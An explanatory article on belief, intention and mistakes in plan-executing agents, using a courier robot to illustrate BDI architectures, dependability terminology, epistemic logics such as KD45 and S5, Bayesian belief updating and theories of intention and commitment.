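# Belief, intention and mistake in agents that execute plans

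## What can go wrong when an agent carries out a plan?

In artificial intelligence, a plan-executing agent is a robot or program that carries out a series of steps to reach a goal, in surroundings it does not fully control. Most designs include a model, which stores the agent's information about its surroundings. The goal is a condition the agent has chosen to bring about, and the plan is a set of steps meant to do so. An executor turns the steps into movements or commands, and sensors report what the surroundings are like. Researchers call the contents of the model *beliefs*, without implying that the agent is conscious. A belief is whatever the agent takes to be true and acts on, and it may be false. The *world state* is what is actually true.

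An agent that carries out a plan can fail because it believed something false, because it did something other than what it meant to do, or because its plan would not have worked even if every step had gone as intended. "Mistake" here means any of these. They need different fixes but can look identical to an observer.

### A courier and its three steps

Suppose a courier robot stands in room A and must deliver a parcel to room B. Planning researchers describe each step of a plan by its preconditions, which must hold for the step to work, and its effects, the changes the step should make.

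| Step | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| pickup | robot in A, parcel in A, hand empty | parcel held; parcel no longer lying in A, hand no longer empty |
| move | robot in A, door open | robot in B; robot no longer in A |
| putdown | robot in B, parcel held | parcel in B, hand empty; parcel no longer held |

A planner can check a plan by running it forward without moving anything. Let *b* be the set of facts the robot believes. If *b* contains all the preconditions of a step *a*, the predicted set after the step is

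*b*′ = (*b* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

where add(*a*) contains the facts the step makes true and del(*a*) the facts it makes false. The courier starts from {robot in A, parcel in A, hand empty, door open}. Pickup gives {robot in A, parcel held, door open}, move gives {robot in B, parcel held, door open}, and putdown gives {robot in B, parcel in B, hand empty, door open}. The last set contains the goal, so the plan passes.

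The table lists seven preconditions. The robot's own earlier steps establish two of them, that it is in B and that it is holding the parcel. The other five depend on its starting beliefs. One of those five, that the door is open, must stay true while the robot handles the parcel, but the calculation doesn't check the actual door.

Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, made this gap explicit early on. Writing at the Stanford Research Institute, he separated the external world from the robot's internal model of it, and the actions that interact with the world from the robot's descriptions of those actions. The second distinction matters as much as the first. "Pickup" in the table describes an action in which metal fingers close, and they can close without picking anything up. Munson concluded that a robot must monitor whether its plan is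 succeeding when its software cannot fully model its environment.

Working delivery robots face the same problems as the courier. Their information may be out of date, incomplete or uncertain, and their actions can fail in many ways. *Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments*, by Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher, gives these reasons for building a monitoring system for a mobile robot, and demonstrates the system in two office delivery scenarios.

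### The belief-desire-intention cycle

In many early systems, one component planned the entire course of action and another executed it, returning control to the planner if a step did not have its intended effect. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, objected that an agent can get much of the information it needs only while carrying out the plan. For example, someone driving to the airport learns which lane to take while on the road. They also objected that these systems took as long as they needed to plan, however urgent the situation.

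Their alternative was the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which they tested on a robot named Flakey. PRS has a database of current beliefs, a set of current goals, a library of plans and a stack of the plans it has adopted, which serve as its intentions. An interpreter works on all four. The designers imagined the robot as an astronaut's assistant on a space station. When asked for a wrench, the robot works out where the wrench is kept, plans a route and goes there. If the wrench is missing, the robot may reason about how to locate it, and if it returns without the wrench, it explains why. If it notices a malfunction light during the errand, it can deal with the malfunction first and then resume.

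In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff described the general design behind PRS and its successors. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent explicitly stores its beliefs, desires and intentions. Desires are objectives, which may be incompatible with one another, and an intention is a goal or plan the agent has committed to. Rao and Georgeff trace the design to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning and can't be reduced to beliefs and desires.

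At the start of a cycle, the courier robot receives a delivery request, detects a parcel in room A with its camera, and updates its belief store. The interpreter then searches the plan library for plans that fit. Each plan has a trigger (here, a new delivery request), a precondition for using it, and a body listing the actions or subgoals. If several plans fit, a deliberation procedure chooses among them. The robot adopts the chosen plan as an intention by putting it on the stack, and executes one step, the pickup. It then collects any new events, drops any intention that has succeeded or that it now believes impossible, and starts the next cycle.

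Because the robot takes one step per turn, it can detect between pickup and move that someone has shut the door. Rao and Georgeff point out that an ordinary computer program, once started, runs to completion without reassessing whether it is still worth running. A BDI agent can reassess, but it relies on its belief store to do so. The interpreter tests the precondition "door open" by looking for that entry among the beliefs, without checking the door itself.

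An agent's beliefs can easily be wrong. In Rao and Georgeff's design, the agent recognises events only after they have occurred, so its beliefs always lag slightly behind the world. Sensing is also local. Their main application, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, received wind readings only from some aircraft, at some times and places, and had to estimate the rest of the wind field. They chose the word "belief" over "knowledge" because the agent's stored information need only describe the likely state of the environment, and may rest on assumptions, such as the accuracy of a sensor, that sometimes turn out to be false. The logic they adopt for belief requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily true.

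### A shut door, an empty hand and a missing key

A plan can fail because the agent has a false belief. The courier robot's camera recorded an open door at nine o'clock, and a passer-by shut it five minutes later, but the belief store still contains "door open". The robot adopts a sound plan, picks up the parcel properly, drives toward room B and reaches a closed door. The same movements would have delivered the parcel if the belief had been true.

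Suppose the door is open and every starting belief is true. The robot intends to pick up the parcel, but its gripper closes two centimetres short and grasps nothing. If the executor writes the predicted effects of pickup into the belief store as soon as the motor stops, the robot believes that it holds the parcel. It moves to B, opens its empty gripper, and records a delivery. If the executor instead waits for a touch sensor to confirm the grip, "parcel held" never enters the store and the robot has a reason to stop.

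In *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, Georgeff and Ingrand applied a version of PRS to a simulated space shuttle, and it took the second course. To close a valve, the system asked the astronaut to move a switch, then waited for a separate indicator of the valve's position before concluding that the valve had closed. A healthy valve takes about two seconds to move, and during that time the switch and indicator don't match. A system that treated every mismatch as a malfunction would therefore raise an alarm each time anyone closed a valve. To avoid this, one of the PRS monitoring procedures suspended itself until the two matched or ten seconds had passed, and only then decided whether to notify anyone.

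The plan itself can be unsound. Suppose the door is locked, the robot correctly believes this, and the gripper works. But the person who wrote the delivery plan for the library worked in a building without locks, and gave the plan a precondition that mentions the robot, the parcel and the hand but not the door. The interpreter finds that the precondition holds and adopts the plan. The robot arrives at the locked door with the parcel in its hand, but the plan has no step for unlocking the door. The robot has believed nothing false about the rooms and has done only what it intended. The forward check described above would have caught the problem, since "door open" is missing from the robot's beliefs when the move action is due. An interpreter that takes ready-made plans from a library does not have to run that check, so the soundness of the plan depends on its author.

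An onlooker would see the robot stop with its parcel whether the door was shut or locked. The two cases differ in the robot's belief store. In one case the robot needs to learn something about the door, and in the other it already knew about the door and needs a better plan.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computing sort the same events by their place in a causal chain. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service, as when the courier reports that it has finished but room B contains no parcel. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as the entry "parcel held" in the belief store of a robot whose hand is empty. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized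 cause" of an error. In the robot's case, the fault might be a badly calibrated arm that reaches two centimetres short.

Under the last definition, someone has to judge where the cause lies. An investigator could stop at the arm, or go on to the technician who calibrated it, or to the manual the technician followed. A fault can also be present in a system for a long time without having any effect. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it causes an error, and active when it does. The badly calibrated arm may be harmless for months if all the parcels are large. The missing unlocking step in the library's plan is dormant until somebody locks the door.

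An error does not always lead to failure. In another of Georgeff and Ingrand's simulated cases, a pressure sensor on a shuttle propellant tank jams at 170 pounds per square inch, where regulators normally deliver about 245. The jammed sensor is the fault and the false reading is the error. The reading sets off a low-pressure alarm, and the PRS component that handles alarms requests the tank pressure from a second component to make sure the alarm is valid. The second component has meanwhile independently detected that the tank's two sensors disagree. It would have been a failure if the crew had shut off a healthy tank because of the alarm.

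Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. If the dispatcher writes "room B" but the recipient moved to room C last week, the courier can deliver to B exactly as specified and still not reach the recipient. The courier cannot discover this by checking its work against the specification. A plan executor suits a narrower definition, in which a failure is a task not done as specified.

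### Changing the list or changing the basket

The engineering terms locate a problem in a chain of causes, but they do not settle whether the agent should revise what it believes or redo what it did. The most useful distinction for that question comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* appeared in 1957. Michael Thompson recounts her illustration in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998). A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may be identical. Suppose both include "milk", but the basket contains cream. The detective has made a mistake in judgment, which he corrects by changing his list, while the shopper has made a mistake in performance, which he corrects by changing what is in the basket.

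The same wrong action can be a mistake of belief or a mistake in carrying out the plan, depending on what the agent had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) mentions a walker who intends to go home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turn. If she thought the left fork was shorter, she was wrong about the roads. If she knew it was longer and turned left out of habit, her beliefs were correct and she made the mistake in carrying out her plan.

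Philosophers commonly explain Anscombe's contrast by saying that beliefs and intentions have opposite "directions of fit", meaning that beliefs should fit the world and the world should come to fit intentions. Frost (2012) calls direction of fit a hopeless idea because it treats thinking and acting as mirror images when they are not. A robot designer can use the shopping list example without settling that dispute, because the example needs only the rule about what to change. Correcting an action is still harder for the courier robot than correcting a belief, since it can correct a belief by changing an entry in memory but has to act again to correct an action, and the second grasp can miss too.

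Unsound plans are harder to classify as one of Anscombe's two kinds of mistake. Rao and Georgeff suggest that plans are a special form of belief, since a plan in the library amounts to a claim that certain steps bring about a certain result in a given situation. On this reading, the missing unlocking step is a mistake like the detective's, and the remedy is to rewrite the plan. But once the robot has adopted the plan, it also works as a shopping list, and a shopper whose list includes something the shop does not stock has to change the list. It is clearer to treat unsound plans as a separate kind of mistake.

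When the courier robot's hand has closed on nothing, the robot needs both of Anscombe's corrections, first to its belief and then to its action. It intended to hold the parcel, so it should grasp again. But pickup requires an empty hand and a parcel in room A, and the interpreter checks the belief store for both conditions. If the store contains "parcel held", the robot cannot select pickup until it corrects that belief.

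## Can an agent tell what it believes from what is true?

When the courier robot reaches a closed door, its belief store still contains "door open". A designer can correctly say that the robot believes the door is open when it is shut. Whether the robot could believe this about itself depends on the definition of "believes", and logicians have a standard one.

In the definition that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, an agent believes *p* when *p* holds in every world the agent considers possible. A "world" is one complete way the facts under discussion might be. A robot that has not yet looked at the door considers two worlds possible, one with the door open and one with it shut, so it believes neither that the door is open nor that it is shut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of a woman who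 can't see whether there is a hen in her yard or whether there is a dog there. With two unknown facts, she has four worlds to consider, and each further unknown fact doubles the number.

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) defined the beliefs of BDI agents in the same way. Their agent has more than one "belief-accessible" world because it lacks information, and it takes the actual world to be one of them. It may be wrong about that, in which case it has a false belief.

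### Four axioms for belief and a fifth for knowledge

B*p* means "the agent believes *p*", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". Logicians draw the worlds as points. They draw an arrow from one world to another if the agent, in the first world, would consider the second possible. Each of the usual axioms corresponds to a condition on the arrows.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning | Condition on the arrows |
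|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(*p* → *q*) → (B*p* → B*q*) | The agent draws the conclusion when it believes the premises | none |
| D | B*p* → ¬B¬*p* | The agent never believes both *p* and not-*p* | every world has an arrow leading out |
| 4 | B*p* → BB*p* | If the agent believes *p*, it believes that it does | if *x* leads to *y* and *y* to *z*, then *x* leads to *z* |
| 5 | ¬B*p* → B¬B*p* | If the agent does not believe *p*, it believes that it does not | if *x* leads to both *y* and *z*, then *y* leads to *z* |
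| T | B*p* → *p* | What the agent believes is true | every world has an arrow to itself |

The first four axioms, with the rule that the agent believes every theorem of the logic, make up the system KD45. Adding T gives S5, a common logic of knowledge, in which B is read as "knows". T rules out knowing that a door is open when it is shut, though an agent can still believe it. Both Hintikka and Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, treated the failure of T as the defining difference between belief and knowledge. It is still usual to pair KD45 with belief and S5 with knowledge, as *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (2025) does.

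*Reasoning Under the Principle of Maximum Entropy for Modal Logics* (2013) describes a simpler model for a single agent, which lists the worlds the agent considers possible and marks one world as real. In S5 the real world must be on the list, while in KD45 the list must contain at least one world but may omit the real one.

The robot at the closed door needs only two worlds.

| World | Door | Worlds the robot considers possible there |
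|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ (the actual world) | shut | *w*₂ only |
| *w*₂ | open | *w*₂ only |

These arrows satisfy the conditions for D, 4 and 5. They break the condition for T, because *w*₁ has no arrow to itself. Let *p* be "the door is open". At *w*₁, *p* is false, but the robot believes *p* because *p* holds in *w*₂. The designer's description is therefore true at *w*₁. However, the only world the robot considers possible is *w*₂, where the door is open and the robot believes that it is. The label "actual world" is part of the designer's drawing, and the robot has no access to it.

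Designers can use this separation. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) check the decision-making part of systems such as satellites and adaptive cruise control. They prove that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. Proving that nothing bad ever happens needs a model of the real world, which may contain assumptions that users can't find. To check what the agent believes, a program can try every combination of perceptions the agent might receive, whatever the world is actually like. A robot could therefore pass the check and still drive into a door it wrongly believes to be open. Dennis and colleagues accept this, and say that their guarantees cover the system's decisions but not its effects on the world.

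### Why the robot believes that its beliefs are true

In KD45, the formula B(B*p* → *p*) is a theorem. It means the agent believes that if it believes *p*, then *p* is true.

1. Suppose the agent believes *p*. If *p* is true, then "if I believe *p*, then *p*" is true as well, whatever the agent believes. That is a matter of plain logic, so the agent believes it, and by axiom K it believes B*p* → *p*.
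2. Suppose the agent does not believe *p*. By axiom 5 it believes ¬B*p*. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so by K the agent again believes B*p* → *p*.

One of the two cases must hold, so the agent believes B*p* → *p* for every *p*. Suppose it also believed the designer's description of it, "I believe *p*, and *p* is false". This would contradict its first belief, which axiom D forbids. The designer can consistently write "the robot believes the door is open, and it is shut", but the robot cannot consistently believe this about its own present belief.

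Halpern (2013), in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty*, proved more generally that a formula is a theorem of S5 exactly when KD45 proves that the agent believes it. So a KD45 agent believes of itself everything that S5 states about a knower, including axiom T. It therefore can't use these logical principles to tell which of its beliefs are knowledge and which only seem to be.

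The limit depends on the agent having accurate access to its own beliefs. In *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Yamada (2026) shows that an agent can believe any consistent sentence if D holds but neither 4 nor 5 does. Yamada's method is to add a new world with a single arrow to a world where the sentence is true. In the robot's model, we can add a world *w*₀ with an arrow only to *w*₁. At *w*₀ the robot believes "I believe the door is open, and it is shut". But the door is shut in *w*₁, so at *w*₀ the robot actually believes the door is shut, and it escapes the limit only by being wrong about its own beliefs.

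Yamada's main example is a sentence that the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous, "*p* is true but I do not believe *p*". To believe it, an agent must believe *p*. By axiom 4, the agent then believes that it believes *p*, which contradicts the second half of the sentence. Yamada shows that D and 4 together rule out this belief, and that without 4 an agent can hold it, even if the agent satisfies 5.

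A designer might add a second label, "known", for entries that the robot has checked, but this can make the problem worse. Suppose the robot believes whatever it knows, its beliefs are consistent, and whenever it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. If it believes it knows the door is open but doesn't know it, then it knows, and therefore believes, that it doesn't know, which contradicts its belief that it does. So if the robot believes it knows the door is open, it must know it, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Frans Voorbraak. Since knowledge is true, the door must then be open, which is absurd for a robot with an old camera image. The sensible assumption to drop is that the robot always knows when it lacks knowledge. When the door is shut, the robot doesn't know that it is open, but it has no way of telling that it doesn't know.

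### Believing that some belief is false

People often say that some of their beliefs must be wrong, though they can't say which. Steinsvold (2020), in *Some Formal Semantics for Epistemic Modesty*, calls this the axiom of epistemic modesty and argues that accepting it is reasonable given humanity's record. But under the usual interpretation of "some belief", the axiom is inconsistent with KD45. The arrow conditions for KD45 require every world the agent considers possible to have an arrow to itself. In such a world everything the agent believes is true, so the agent can't consider it possible that one of its beliefs is false.

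Steinsvold separates two easily confused claims. The first is that, for each of its beliefs, an agent believes that belief to be correct. The second is that the agent believes all its beliefs to be correct. The first seems reasonable, since an agent with good grounds for a belief should think it true, but the second sounds conceited. Steinsvold offered two alternative interpretations of "some belief" that keep KD45 and the first claim but allow the agent to be modest, meaning that it believes at least one of its beliefs is false. Dekker (2024), in *KD45 with Propositional Quantifiers*, proved the two interpretations equivalent. Modesty is also self-fulfilling. If all of a modest agent's beliefs were true, its belief that at least one is false would also be true, which is a contradiction, so at least one of its beliefs must be false.

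Self-trust can also lead an agent to believe false claims if it can reason about sentences that refer to themselves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies Löb's theorem to this case. Let *q* be any claim, and let *s* be the sentence "if I believe this sentence, then *q*". The agent can reason that if it believes *s*, it also believes that it believes *s*, and so it believes *q*. It trusts its own belief in *q*, so it concludes that if it believes *s*, then *q*. This is what *s* states, so the agent believes *s*, and therefore *q*. Since *q* can be any claim, a KD45 agent that can handle such sentences ends up believing everything. Ahrenbach expects advanced artificial agents to be able to handle them and proposes weaker axioms. The courier avoids the problem because its language covers only doors, rooms and parcels, so it can't form sentences about its own beliefs.

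The limit on believing oneself wrong applies only to an agent's own present beliefs, and a robot can represent many other mistakes. If it stores times with its beliefs, it can believe that at nine o'clock it believed the door was open when the door was shut, because no axiom requires its past beliefs to agree with what was true at the time. It can also believe that somebody else is wrong. Holliday and Pacuit give the example of Ann believing that Bob believes some false proposition. A robot can also be in doubt. If it considers both an open-door world and a shut-door world possible, it believes neither that the door is open nor that it is shut, and by axiom 5 it believes that it has no belief either way. It then has a reason to look at the door before planning a route through it.

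### How sure is the robot about the door?

Possible worlds can't represent degrees of doubt, since a world is either on the robot's list or off it. Suppose the list contains only the world where the door is open, and a sensor reports that the door is shut. If the robot crosses off every world that disagrees with the sensor, it has none left, and axiom D fails. The robot needs a way to bring back worlds it had ruled out, such as the plausibility rankings used in theories of belief revision.

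Probabilities offer another way. The robot gives each world a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and its degree of belief in *p* is the total weight of the worlds where *p* holds. Say it gives 0.9 to "open" and 0.1 to "shut". It then checks a door sensor that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the door is open or shut, and the sensor reads "shut". By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the door is open is

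(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

The robot still believes the door is probably open, because its initial confidence was higher than the sensor's reliability. A second "shut" reading lowers the probability it assigns to "open" to 0.36, provided the sensor's errors are independent. If the sensor is stuck, the second reading adds no information, and the robot will have changed its belief for no good reason.

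The robot can now give some probability to being wrong at this moment. Suppose it counts as believing anything it gives a probability of at least 0.9, and is certain of its own probabilities. Before it checks the sensor, it gives a probability of 0.1 to "I believe the door is open, and it is shut", which the KD45 robot had to rule out.

Small doubts add up across many beliefs. Suppose the robot's plan rests on twenty independent beliefs, each held at 0.9. The probability that all of them are true is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The robot therefore has good reason to accept each belief and almost as good reason, at 0.88, to expect that at least one is false. This is a numerical example of Steinsvold's modesty. The robot doesn't contradict itself, because believing each claim in this sense doesn't commit it to believing them all together. Two independent claims at 0.9 are both true with probability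 0.81, which is below the threshold. If all twenty beliefs instead came from the same map, they might be true or false together, and the probability that all are true could be as high as 0.9.

An agent that is completely certain of something again cannot tell what it believes from what is true. Halpern showed that if belief means probability 1, and the agent's probabilities are the same in every world, its beliefs obey exactly the axioms of KD45. Such an agent can have a false belief only in a world to which it gives probability 0. If the courier starts out certain that the door is open, it stays certain under Bayes' rule no matter how many times its sensor reads "shut". So a designer who wants the robot to learn from its sensors should have it give some probability to every world that could turn out to be real.

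### The price of keeping doubts

Many plan-executing agents use no probabilities. In *SPA* (Best, Narang and Manocha, 2020), virtual characters walk around a simulated museum or trade show and ask one another for directions. Each character stores its beliefs as a list of facts, for instance that it has key 1, that key 1 opens safe 1, and that safe 2 is not locked. A fact missing from the list counts as unknown, whereas many planners would treat it as false, and the planner can have the character explore or ask someone to find out. When new information contradicts a fact on the list, the program removes the old fact.

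A list like this takes little memory or computation. Twenty yes-or-no facts need only twenty entries, the planner can read them directly, and Best and colleagues could run tens of characters at interactive speeds. But a character doubts only facts that are missing from the list. If "safe 2 is not locked" is on the list and false, nothing prompts the character to ask about it. The list also doesn't record where an entry came from, so when a careful inspection and a passing remark conflict, the character can't weigh one against the other.

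A full probabilistic belief state for the same twenty facts needs a weight for each of 2²⁰ worlds, which is more than a million numbers. A designer can cut this to twenty by treating the facts as independent, but the robot then can't represent how they are connected. It might learn that the lights are off in room B without becoming any less confident that somebody is there to open the door. The designer also has to supply starting probabilities and each sensor's error rates, which are also beliefs that may be wrong. The robot still needs a rule for acting, because a probability of 0.69 doesn't determine whether it should set off or look again.

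Probabilities also leave out where a belief came from. A robot may give the door a 0.5 chance of being open because it has never looked, in which case it should look, or because two good sensors disagree, in which case it should check the sensors. To tell these cases apart, it has to store its evidence as well as the probability. Even a plain list can store some of this evidence, such as "door open, according to the camera, at nine o'clock". That entry takes up far less space than a million weights, and it gives the robot something to check when the door turns out to be shut.

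### Believing every consequence

The most common objection to these logics is that no real agent could satisfy them. If the agent believes *p*, and *q* follows from *p*, then *q* holds in every world where *p* does, so by definition the agent also believes *q*. It therefore believes every theorem of logic, however hard to prove, and every consequence of its other beliefs. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. For example, the courier that set off for a locked door with no unlocking step in its plan had beliefs about the door and the plan that implied the plan would fail. By the possible-worlds definition it already believed the plan would fail, but its interpreter had never derived that consequence.

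Hintikka saw the problem, and wrote that a person who knows *p* may fail to see that *q* follows from it. He first reinterpreted the logic as describing what an agent is committed to, given what it knows. On this reading, denying a consequence is "indefensible" even if the agent hasn't noticed it. Critics such as Roderick Chisholm objected that the word places the fault in the claim, when the problem is the agent's limited ability to reason. Hintikka later suggested that agents also consider some impossible worlds, because they fail to notice the contradictions in them. The courier might consider a world in which its plan gets it through a locked door without unlocking it. This fits how people make mistakes, but if impossible worlds can contain anything, hardly any principle about belief holds, so the theory needs to restrict them.

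Fagin and Halpern proposed a third reply in 1987. An agent *implicitly* believes all the consequences of its beliefs, but it *explicitly* believes only those it is also aware of. This distinction suits a robot with an interpreter well. Its explicit beliefs are the ones in its store, its implicit beliefs are everything that follows from them, and the forward check on a plan is one way of making implicit beliefs explicit. The drawback is that someone must specify what the agent is aware of, because the logic does not.

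Logical omniscience does little to weaken the proof that an agent believes its own beliefs are true, because the proof uses axiom K only for very short steps that a modest reasoner could manage. Axiom 5 requires more of the reasoner. A robot that believes only what is in its store can find out that it doesn't believe *p* by searching the store and finding no entry for *p*. If it also believes whatever follows from its entries, it has to establish that *p* doesn't follow from them, which can be very hard.

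A real store can also break axiom D. One procedure might write "door shut" after a sensor reading, while "door open" and "I believe the door is open" remain from earlier. The store is then inconsistent. It contains the designer's description, but the robot has not recognised its mistake, and whether it drives at the door may depend on which entry the interpreter finds first.

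## What does an intention add to beliefs and goals?

Suppose the courier robot wants the parcel in room B and believes that two corridors of equal length lead there. Its beliefs and goals give it no reason to prefer either corridor, so it has to pick one. If it picks the left corridor but doesn't store that choice, it has to choose again at the next step. Michael Bratman argued that agents with limited time to think need intentions to settle such questions and keep them settled. Leask explains in *GROVE*, a thesis on how agents revise their intentions, that an intention in Bratman's sense is a course of action, often only partly worked out. The agent commits to it and so avoids deliberating repeatedly about what to do next.

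Bratman gave intentions three roles. First, an intention creates problems for further planning. Once the courier intends to deliver the parcel, it has to find a route and a way to grip the box, though it can leave the details until it needs them. Second, an intention rules out incompatible options, acting as what Bratman called a "filter of admissibility". A courier that intends to be in room B at ten need not consider a request to be in room D at ten. Third, an agent tracks whether its attempts to carry out an intention succeed and is inclined to try again if they fail, whereas a robot that merely wished the parcel were in B could ignore a missed grasp.

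Thomason (2016), in *The Little Nell Problem*, gives a human example of planning around an intention. Someone who intends to spend August in London can plan to see a play at the Globe Theatre that month, and has to rule out going to the San Francisco opera. But people sometimes have good reason to cancel a trip. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, says an agent has to strike a balance, since one that acts too hastily gets bad results and one that constantly reconsiders gets nothing done. A theory of intention therefore has to specify when an agent may give up an intention.

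### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), defined intention in terms of beliefs and goals. Their main building block is the *persistent goal*, which Creel restates as follows:

P-GOAL *p* ≡ G(LATER *p*) ∧ B¬*p* ∧ BEFORE(B*p* ∨ B□¬*p*, ¬G(LATER *p*))

G means "the agent has the goal that", B means "the agent believes that", and □ means "from now on". LATER *p* means that *p* is false now but will be true later. BEFORE(*x*, *y*) means that if *y* ever becomes true, *x* becomes true first. Let *p* be "the parcel is in location B".

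| Clause | Meaning for the courier |
|---|---|
| G(LATER *p*) | In every future the courier has chosen to pursue, the parcel gets to B |
| B¬*p* | The courier believes the parcel is not in B yet |
| BEFORE(B*p* ∨ B□¬*p*, ¬G(LATER *p*)) | If the courier ever drops the goal, it must first believe that the parcel is in B or that it never will be |

The BEFORE clause makes the goal a commitment. Without it, the courier could have the goal at nine o'clock and lose it five minutes later for no reason. Because of the clause, a courier that knows its grasp has missed still has the goal, and so has a reason to grasp again.

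Under this definition, an agent can have a persistent goal for two things together without having one for each. Suppose the courier is committed to having the parcel in B and the door shut, and the door is already shut. The courier has no persistent goal of shutting the door, because it does not believe that the door is open.

Cohen and Levesque then defined intention as a special kind of persistent goal. An agent intends an action if it is committed to doing it immediately after believing that it is about to do it. This excludes actions the agent performs without realising. An agent intends a state, such as the parcel being in B, if it is committed to bringing that state about by some series of actions. Beforehand, it must believe that some series will work and accept that the one it performs might be that series. The courier can therefore intend to deliver the parcel before it has chosen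 a route.

This definition has trouble with repeated actions. According to Creel, the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that an agent that has just performed an action believes it has done so, and B¬*p* then prevents it from having a persistent goal of having done it. A courier that has just closed its gripper on nothing could not intend to close it again. Creel's remedy is to include the expected outcome in the intention. The courier can intend to close its gripper and thereby hold the parcel, because it has not yet achieved that.

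### Rao and Georgeff's separate set of worlds

Rao and Georgeff did not define intention in terms of anything else. In their logic, an agent has belief worlds, goal worlds and intention worlds. Its goals are whatever is true in all its goal worlds, and it intends whatever is true in all its intention worlds. Each world is a tree of possible futures, whose branches represent the choices still open to the agent.

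Goal worlds and intention worlds come from pruning these trees. Suppose the courier believes it can take the left corridor, take the right corridor or recharge. A goal world leaves out the futures in which the courier recharges instead of delivering. An intention world also leaves out the right corridor, once the courier has committed to the left one. Rao and Georgeff require every belief world to contain a goal world, and every goal world to contain an intention world. As a result, an agent that intends something must believe that at least one available future includes it, but need not believe that this future will happen.

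The two theories disagree about what makes a goal into an intention. One courier robot might keep its goal until it has delivered a parcel, while another drops the same goal at five past nine for no reason. By Cohen and Levesque's definition, only the first robot had a persistent goal at nine, even if both had exactly the same beliefs and goals at the time. Rao and Georgeff treat the intention as part of the agent's present state and add a separate rule for how long it lasts, so a designer can change the rule without changing what it means to intend something.

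The theories also differ over whether an agent knows its own intentions. Rao and Georgeff adopt an axiom that an agent with an intention believes it has that intention. Creel points out that Cohen and Levesque's agent need not be aware of its BEFORE clause, so it can be wrong about its own commitments. Creel thinks a commitment the agent is wrong about could still guide its actions.

The main argument for reducing intention to belief and goal is simplicity. Creel argues that every additional basic operator complicates the logic, and engineers have applied Cohen and Levesque's reductive theory in industrial robotics and in software for teams of agents. Bratman replies that beliefs and desires alone cannot play the role of intentions, as the choice between equal corridors suggests. Cohen and Levesque can accept that the choice matters, since they count goals as choices. The dispute is then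 whether commitment is a fact about how a goal persists or a separate attitude. This makes little difference to a robot designer, because under either theory the program has to store what the robot has chosen and apply a rule for dropping it.

Rao and Georgeff (1995) reported that decision theorists and planning researchers doubted that an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions, while critics from other fields thought these three were not enough. The philosopher Tenenbaum argues in *Minimalism about Intention* that intentions should have a far more modest role in the theory of practical rationality, and that actions should have the main one.

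### Blind, single-minded and open-minded couriers

Rao and Georgeff described three commitment strategies, which are rules for when an agent may drop an intention. In the formulas below, "inev" means "on every future path", "opt" means "on at least one future path", and ◇ means "at some time". *X* U *Y* means that *X* holds until *Y* does, or forever if *Y* never does. *J* is short for I(inev ◇*p*), the agent's intention that *p* will come true on every future path.

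| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | *J* → inev(*J* U B*p*) |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | *J* → inev(*J* U (B*p* ∨ ¬B(opt ◇*p*))) |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has success as a goal | *J* → inev(*J* U (B*p* ∨ ¬G(opt ◇*p*))) |

Suppose the courier robot is on its way to room B when a colleague takes the parcel, carries it there and tells the robot. The robot believes the colleague, so it may drop the intention under any of the three strategies.

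If a trolley crushes the parcel instead, a single-minded courier that sees this may stop, because it no longer believes delivery is possible. An open-minded courier may stop too. Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable, so a courier that stops believing it can deliver the parcel no longer has delivery as a goal.

A blindly committed courier keeps its intention to deliver a parcel until it believes it has done so. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can intend a delivery only if it believes that delivery is possible. So until the courier believes it has delivered the parcel, it can't come to believe that delivery is impossible, even if its camera clearly shows that the parcel has been destroyed.

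If the parcel is intact but the dispatcher cancels the delivery, an open-minded courier that accepts the cancellation gives up its goal and may drop the intention. A single-minded courier has to carry on, because it still believes it can deliver the parcel. Rao and Georgeff also suggest that an agent could mix the strategies by being open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. It could then change its goal but would not reconsider a method once it had chosen one.

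The persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990) is closest to the single-minded strategy. The paper also allows an agent to adopt an intention relative to other beliefs and goals. The courier might intend the delivery only while it believes the dispatcher wants it, and a cancellation would then release the courier from the intention.

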